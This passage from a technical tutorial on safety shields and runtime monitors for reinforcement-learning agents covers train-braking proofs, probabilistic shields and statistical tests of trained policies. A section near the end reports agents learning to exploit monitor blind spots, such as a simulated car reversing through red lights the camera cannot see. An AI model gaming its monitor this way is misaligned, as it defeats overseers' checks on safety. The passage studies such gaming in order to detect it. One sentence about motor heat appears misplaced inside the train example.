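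Motor heat is easier to handle because a higher starting value always leads to a higher value later. A sample at the top of each interval therefore covers the worst case for the whole cell.

Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *UPPAAL COSHY*, automated the method and added an algorithm that merges neighbouring cells with the same allowed actions:

| Model | Cells | Time to compute the shield | Regions after merging |
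|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 1,430,000 | 218 s | 2,972 |
| Voltage converter | 136,800 | 1,430 s | 571 |
| Random walk | 40,000 | 82 s | 60 |
| Water tank | 168 | 0.1 s | 24 |

Merging leaves the shield's decisions unchanged, and a small controller can store the result. Choosing better variables can reduce the number of cells even more. When the grid used the ball's mechanical energy instead of its height, it needed only 1,300 cells, and the tool computed the shield in 5 seconds. Energy stays constant while the ball is in the air, so it separates safe states from unsafe ones more neatly than height does.

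An agent trained only to save effort never hit the ball, and it failed in all 10,000 test runs. When trained under the shield, the agent hit the ball about 35 times in two minutes and never failed in 10,000 runs, so its violation probability is at most 0.053%, with 99% confidence.

The automatic tool can also miss rare outcomes because it draws outcomes from the simulator at random. It lets the designer leave variables out of the grid, and fixes each omitted variable at its initial value. If a designer left out the motor's heat, the shield would treat the motor as cold at every step.

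### Shields from proofs

A mathematical proof can cover every real value without a grid. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, build on a method that uses differential dynamic logic, a logic for programs that interact with physical systems described by differential equations. Their first example is a train at position x with speed v that must stop before point e. At least once every T seconds, the controller either brakes at rate B or accelerates at rate A. It may accelerate only if

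x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ e.

The second and third terms are the distance the train covers while accelerating, and the last term is the distance it then needs to stop. The proof shows that x + v²/(2B) ≤ e holds at the start and after every decision, so the train can always stop in time. Whenever the agent chooses to accelerate, the shield checks the first inequality and brakes if the inequality does not hold.

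Suppose v = 20 m/s, A = 0.5 m/s², B = 1 m/s² and T = 2 s. The train travels 41 metres while accelerating and then needs 220.5 metres to stop, so the shield allows acceleration only if at least 261.5 metres remain. With 250 metres left, the shield blocks acceleration. One-step lookahead would allow it because the train would still be 209 metres from the limit two seconds later, although that would be too close to stop in time.

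If the agent chooses an action every T seconds, it may run the motor when h + T < 10, and it may always let the motor rest.

The proof guarantees safety only if the real train behaves as the model assumes. If worn brakes achieve 0.8 m/s² instead of the assumed 1 m/s², a train that accelerates with 261.5 metres left overshoots by about 55 metres. A designer can assume weaker brakes, but the train will then brake earlier than it needs to most of the time.

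Feng and colleagues reduce this loss by letting the shield use measurements. In their second example, the real acceleration is θu + φ, where u is the commanded acceleration and θ and φ are unknown. The proof uses a lower bound on θ and an upper bound on φ, so it holds for any correct bounds. Suppose B = 1 and the initial bounds are θ ≥ 0.7 and φ ≤ 0.1. The guaranteed braking rate is then 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6, and a train at 20 m/s needs 333 metres to stop. If measurements narrow the bounds to θ ≥ 0.9 and φ ≤ 0.02, the distance falls to 227 metres. The method requires that better bounds never make the shield less permissive, so new information can't turn a safe position into an unsafe one. Because the measurements are noisy, the guarantee becomes probabilistic, and it still depends on the linear formula and the noise model being correct.

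### When no shield exists

Sometimes the environment can force a violation from the initial state, so no shield is possible. Solving the game reveals this, but the environment's winning strategy may be too large for a person to understand. In *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields*, Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues (2025) search for short explanations instead.

In the first example, the environment chooses a whole number x at each step and the agent answers with a whole number y. If x is below 2, the agent's next y must be above 1. If x is at least 2, the current y must be below x. The environment can play 1 and then 2, which leaves the agent without a legal second move because no whole number is above 1 and below 2. The method detects this by using a solver to check whether some sequence of k environment moves causes a violation whatever the agent does. No such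 sequence exists for k = 1, but one does for k = 2.

Some explanations are unconditional, while others have to be conditional, meaning that the environment's moves depend on what the agent has done. Rodríguez and colleagues illustrate both kinds with a drone that must avoid obstacles in the wind. In the unconditional explanation, the wind pushes the drone into an obstacle whatever the drone does, so the assumed wind is too strong for any controller. In the conditional one, the drone recovers from a first gust, but a stronger gust from the opposite direction then causes a collision. The designer may decide that the wind cannot change direction so quickly, add this limit to the model and try again.

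Unconditional explanations are quicker to find than conditional ones. With the faster of two encodings, unconditional searches of up to 100 steps took 8 to 14 seconds on industrial benchmarks, plus a few seconds of preparation. Conditional searches of only 10 steps took about 6 to 90 minutes. A long enough conditional search finds an explanation for every unrealisable safety constraint in the supported logic, but an unconditional explanation may not exist. The logic can compare numbers but carries little numerical data from one step to the next, so constraints on an accumulating quantity such as motor heat need other methods.

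Once the designer knows the reason, they can weaken the constraint, rule out unrealistic behaviour of the environment, or accept a small probability of violation. Raman and colleagues weakened the constraint for the robots with the buffer.

### During training or only afterwards

A designer can apply a shield throughout training or add it to a finished policy. Brorholt and colleagues compared the two on a car that has to follow another as closely as possible without crashing. The agent trained with the shield scored 6,912 on a measure where lower is better, while the agent that received it afterwards scored 11,371. The second agent had learned to rely on actions that the shield then blocked, about 13 times per run. Choosing the replacement actions more carefully improved its score by only 5%.

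In the Atari experiments, the timing of blocking made little difference to the scores. In Breakout, for example, agents with the over-actuation constraint scored 302 when blocking applied throughout and 315 when it applied only in evaluation. Unlike a car that brakes too late, an agent blocked from moving in one direction for a single step can usually make up for it straight away.

An agent trained with a shield may never learn to avoid violations by itself. This would explain why blocking unsafe actions only during training left so many violations in Seaquest and Space Invaders. In Lagrangian training, a perfect shield keeps the measured cost at 0, so the multiplier λ falls to 0 and the penalty disappears. Alshiekh and colleagues consider penalizing the agent whenever the shield replaces its action. They point out that the final policy may still include unsafe actions, so the shield has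 to stay on after training.

### Shields that allow some risk

Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, in *SC2*, combine shielding with limits on probability. Their shield restricts how likely the agent is to take each action. Each state carries a promise ν, the probability with which the agent must stay safe from then on. The agent chooses a probability δ(a) for each action and a new promise ν(s′) for each possible next state, subject to

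ν ≤ Σ_a δ(a) Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) ν(s′).

No promise may exceed the highest probability of staying safe that any policy can achieve from that state.

In the depth example, limiting the violation probability to 0.05 gives an initial promise of 0.95. The optimal policy then goes to depth 10 with probability 0.273 and otherwise stays out. The shield allows this because the promises for these two choices, 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.817 and 1, have a weighted average of 0.273 × 0.817 + 0.727 × 1 ≈ 0.95.

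Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy the agent uses in training meets the constraint, and that the best policy under the shield gets as much reward as the best safe policy. Individual episodes can still contain violations, because the constraint limits only their probability. The optimality result assumes an exact solution. In the experiments, a neural network chose the actions, so the safety guarantee still applied but the reward could be lower than the optimum.

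The largest of the four test environments, a version of Pac-Man, had more than 100,000 states. In another, an agent kept a streaming buffer filled, and a simple counting monitor limited its use of the fast setting to half of the steps.

The shield needs the environment's transition probabilities, at least for the parts that affect safety, and the highest achievable safety probability in every state. With a pushdown monitor, no algorithm can compute that safety probability in general. A designer can limit episode length, which makes the product finite, or use lower promises that the agent can certainly keep. Lower promises preserve the guarantee but may reduce the reward.

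## Testing the monitor and the trained policy

*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) notes that most monitoring tools in use have never been proved to match their specifications. A designer should therefore test the monitor before training and the policy afterwards.

### Hand-written traces

The first tests are short traces whose correct verdicts a person can work out. For the nested hazard zones and the motor-heat monitor, they could include the following:

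| Trace | Correct result | Mistake it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| enter A, enter B, exit B, exit A | No violation, empty stack | Wrong symbol pushed or popped |
| enter A, enter B, exit A | Violation at the third event | Zones counted without their order |
| exit A | Violation at the first event | Crash on an empty stack |
| enter A, exit A, exit A | Violation at the third event | Bottom marker popped |
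| One entry more than the maximum depth, then all exits | Whatever rule the designer chose | Limit off by one |
| Motor on for exactly 10 s, then off | No violation | Silent switch applied before the event |
| Motor on for 10.1 s | Violation | Guard that never opens |

The last mistake is easy to make. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, adding 0.1 a hundred times gives slightly less than 10, so a switch that requires a heat of exactly 10 never happens. Storing heat as a whole number of tenths avoids the problem.

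Some tests should start from environment states instead of events, to catch mistakes in the translation function, such as the earlier one that labelled both kinds of zone "A".

### Random traces and a second opinion

The next step is to compare the monitor with a separate program on thousands of random traces. For the zones, the second program can repeatedly delete any entry and its matching exit when they are next to each other, with the entry first. The trace contains a violation exactly when an exit is left over. This method uses no stack, so it is unlikely to share a mistake with the monitor. For motor heat, the second program can be a simulator with much smaller time steps.

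Uniformly random events make poor tests. If the two entry events and two exit events are equally likely, at most 0.2% of 20-event traces are free of violations, and few nest deeply. Generating correct traces from the grammar and then changing one event in half of them gives better tests.

Comparing two programs can't reveal a mistake that both contain, a limit that *Who is Debugging the Debuggers?* (2020) acknowledges for its own tests of debugging software. If the same person misunderstood the constraint and wrote both programs, both will give the same wrong verdict. The environment's count of violations is a more independent check. Quint and colleagues reported this count in their Safety Gym experiments, and it matched the automaton's count when they did not use the dense cost.

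### Misread events

A correct monitor can still give wrong verdicts if it reads the wrong events. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson, Logan and Standefer, 2026) defines four basic errors: an event can be lost, repeated, changed into another event or swapped with its neighbour. A designer can introduce each error into the test traces and see which verdicts change.

A constraint is immune to a type of error if an error of that type never changes the verdict. For example, "Never touch a person" is immune to repeated events but not to lost ones. The zone constraint is not immune to any of the four types. Kauffman, Havelund and Fischmeister prove in *What Can We Monitor Over Unreliable Channels?* that a constraint immune to one error of a given type is also immune to any number of them.

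Monitors also differ in how long an error lasts. The no-dithering automaton is back in the correct state after at most three correctly read events, provided no violation, real or false, resets it in the meantime. A stack can stay wrong for the rest of the episode:

| What the robot does | Event the monitor misses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| enter A, enter B, exit B, exit A | enter B | False alarm at "exit B" |
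| enter A, enter B, exit A | enter B | Missed violation |
| enter A, exit A, enter B, seal | exit A | False alarm at "seal" |

In the last row, the stack still holds an A for a zone the robot has left, so the "seal" monitor treats every later "seal" event as a violation.

If the monitor misreads each step independently with probability 0.001, a 500-step episode contains at least one error with probability 1 − 0.999^500 ≈ 0.39. If every error corrupts the stack permanently, the stack is wrong on about 21% of steps on average. For the no-dithering automaton, the figure is at most about 0.3%.

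Real-valued variables drift in a similar way. Suppose the monitor reads a running motor as idle for a tenth of a second. Its heat estimate falls by 0.05 instead of rising by 0.1, and the error of 0.15 remains until a long rest brings both the real and estimated heat to 0. The total time spent in a contaminated room never returns to 0, so errors in it last until the end of the episode.

Random errors partly cancel, so they accumulate more slowly than a constant bias of similar size. Over 10,000 steps, independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.01 add up to a typical error of 1, but a bias of 0.01 per step adds up to 100. The designer can distinguish them by running the monitor for much longer than a normal episode, measuring its error relative to a precise simulator, and plotting that error over time. A bias makes the error grow in proportion to time, while random errors make it grow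 with the square root of time.

### When the monitor knows that events are missing

*Optimal Runtime Verification of Finite State Properties over Lossy Event Streams* (Kushwaha, Purandare and Dwyer, 2020) studies finite monitors for streams where the number of lost events is known. The monitor tracks every state it could be in and reports a violation only if all of them are violating, so it never raises a false alarm. A variant that reports a violation if any of these states is violating suits a shield better, because it never misses a violation.

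The first version of the monitor was tested on 26 software properties, using random traces of 5 to 10 events. When each event had a 10% chance of starting a gap of about three missing events, the monitor detected between 60% and 95% of violations, depending on the property. With a 30% chance and gaps of about six events, it detected between 15% and 71%. These tests never dropped the events that create a new object to monitor, because later events about that object would then be impossible to check. Missing a zone entry is a comparable loss, so a stack monitor could do worse than these results.

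Tracking every possible configuration is also harder with a stack. If one event is lost when the stack is BA⊥, the robot may have entered either kind of zone, left B, broken the rule or done nothing relevant. That gives five possible configurations, and the number can grow exponentially with the length of the gap.

*Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence* (2026) uses the term "silent false all-clear" for a monitor that reports neither a violation nor missing evidence when a violation has occurred. Numbering the events helps prevent this. In *A Resilient Runtime-Verification Fabric for Security Monitoring of Critical Edge-IoT Infrastructure* (2026), a gap in the numbers changes "no violation" to "unknown". Reported violations remain valid because the method covers properties for which additional events cannot cancel a violation. Under the zone constraint, however,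 a missing entry event can make a correct exit look like a violation. After a gap, both "violation" and "no violation" should therefore become "unknown" until the robot is known to be outside every zone and the monitor can safely empty its stack.

### Noisy labels in reward machines

Often the monitor has no sign that an event is wrong. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, compare three ways for an agent to estimate the state of a finite reward machine from unreliable readings:

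- Treat the most likely event as certain. One mistake then carries over into every later state.
- Keep a probability for each machine state and update it as though every reading were independent.
- Train a model to predict the machine's state directly from the whole history.

The second method fails when errors repeat. In a mining task, the agent assigns a square a 0.3 probability of containing gold. Digging there twice raises its estimate of having found gold to 0.51, and k digs raise it to 1 − 0.7^k, even though digging again cannot change whether the square contains gold. The third method avoided this mistake and performed well in all four test environments, with results similar to those of an agent that knew the true events. However, it needed training data labelled with the true machine states, which meant 2,000 labelled episodes for each of three environments.

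*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) uses the second method while also learning the reward machine. In one example, a sensor that is right 99% of the time looks for coffee machines. Because these occupy only 2 of 108 squares, the probability that one is there when the sensor reports it is only about 65%. With 80% sensor confidence, the agents learned to visit up to three places in order, but performance began to fall at four and dropped sharply at five. The paper attributes this to a shortage of error-free examples for learning the reward machine. A designer who writes the monitor by hand doesn't have this problem.

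Permanent verdicts also cause a problem for the second method, because small errors add up. If each step appears to have a 0.001 probability of being a violation, the estimated probability that a violation has occurred passes 0.5 after 693 harmless steps. Parac and colleagues saw a similar effect in a task with several noisy sensors, where the estimated probability of completion built up and could end episodes too early.

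These results concern rewards and finite machines, but some of the remedies also apply to safety monitors. A finite constraint monitor can use the same state probabilities, as long as it counts repeated readings of the same thing only once. A stack monitor can keep a short list of the most likely stacks. A trained model can't output a stack of unlimited height, but it could predict whether an A zone is open, which is the one bit the "seal" policy needs. Its training data would have to include deep stacks. For motor heat, the simplest remedy is an occasional temperature reading.

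### Policies that satisfy the monitor but not its purpose

Training can teach a policy to repeatedly trigger a sensor error that would otherwise be rare. If the robot can enter a B zone through a gap that the door sensor doesn't cover, the monitor never pushes a B, and the robot can leave its zones in the wrong order without a penalty.

Li and colleagues documented similar behaviour with a finite reward machine. A simulated car had to collect a package and return home, with a delayed penalty for running a red light. Its only camera faced forwards, so it could not see the light when reversing through the junction. The light was red less than half the time, so the first method always recorded no violation, and the agent learned to reverse through the junction even on red. Agents using the other two methods waited for green.

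That agent's training rewards still included the true penalty. If the same faulty translation function had determined the penalty, the agent would have received none for reversing through a red light and would have had a stronger incentive to do it.

The second method failed in a different environment, where an agent had to make sure three kitchen chores were done before it left the house. Each chore had a 1/3 probability of being done already, and the agent could check only by going into the kitchen. It treated every step outside the kitchen as a new, independent chance that a chore was done, so after ten steps it estimated a 98% probability for each one. It wandered around outside and never did the chores.

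To reveal such behaviour, the designer needs a record that doesn't pass through the translation function, such as the simulator's own state or footage from an overhead camera. The designer compares this record with the monitor's events for both an untrained policy and the trained one. Suppose the monitor misses 2 of 1,000 zone entries before training and 60 of 1,000 afterwards. The policy may have learned to exploit these misses, or its new route may just pass a worse sensor. In either case, the designer needs to repair the translation function, and can then run the same policy again and recount the violations.

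An easier check is to compare how often each event occurs before and after training. If "enter B" almost disappears while the robot still collects rewards available only in B zones, something is wrong.

### What a violation count can establish

The trained policy needs this final test even if training included a large penalty for unsafe behavior. In the bouncing-ball task, Brorholt and colleagues found that a policy trained without a shield was still unsafe despite a penalty of 1,000 for letting the ball stop.

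Suppose a trained policy completes n independent episodes without a violation. If its true violation probability per episode were p, this would happen with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval, which is about 3/n:

| Episodes without a violation | Upper limit on the violation probability |
|---|---|
| 59 | 0.05 |
| 300 | 0.01 |
| 3,000 | 0.001 |
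| 3,000,000 | 0.000001 |

One violation in 3,000 episodes raises the limit to about 0.0016.

The limit applies only to the policy and environment in the test. A new building, a worn brake or further training requires a new test. The episodes must also be independent, so 3,000 runs that share one random building layout provide little evidence about other layouts.

Testing several policies and choosing one that passes also weakens the result. A policy with a true violation probability of 0.001 passes the 3,000-episode test about 5% of the time. If a designer tests 20 such policies, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. The designer should therefore choose a policy first and then test it on new episodes.

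The count also includes only the violations that the monitor detects. If the monitor misses one in five at random, the limit of 0.001 becomes 0.00125. If the policy has learned to cause violations that the monitor doesn't detect, the count gives no limit, so the comparison with an independent record has to come first.

### Deep stacks and rare timings

An overall count can hide a dangerous situation that rarely occurs. In the earlier "seal" example, only 2% of episodes had an A zone below the B zone. A test of 3,000 episodes would contain about 60 of these. Even if all 60 succeed, the designer can conclude only that the violation probability in such episodes is below about 5%. The designer can instead run 3,000 episodes that all start with an A zone below the B zone, then weight the result by 0.02 when estimating the overall rate.

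Parac and colleagues found that a trained policy's traces lack variety because the policy keeps to near-optimal paths. They added examples by listing the paths through the machine. A pushdown monitor has infinitely many paths, but a designer can list them up to a chosen depth and include stacks that differ only near the bottom. Each stack needs a history in the environment that leads to it, or the test may produce failures that could never happen.

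Restarting from saved states guarantees this. Suppose each trip starts with one zone entry, and each later change to the stack is an entry with probability 0.3 and an exit otherwise. Only about one trip in 3,600 then reaches depth 10 before the robot is outside again. The designer can save the simulator's state whenever a run reaches depth 2, start 1,000 new runs from those states, save the ones that reach depth 3, and so on. About 9,000 partial runs then produce about 430 arrivals at depth 10, which would otherwise take about 1.5 million trips. Multiplying the fractions of runs that reach each next level gives the probability of reaching depth 10.

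For clocks and real-valued variables, the rare cases lie close to the guards. The designer can start episodes with the motor's heat just below 10, or with a taxi one step before, at, or one step after its deadline. If there are several clocks, the tests should also vary which one reaches its limit first. Delaying some of the agent's actions by a step shows whether the policy leaves any margin.
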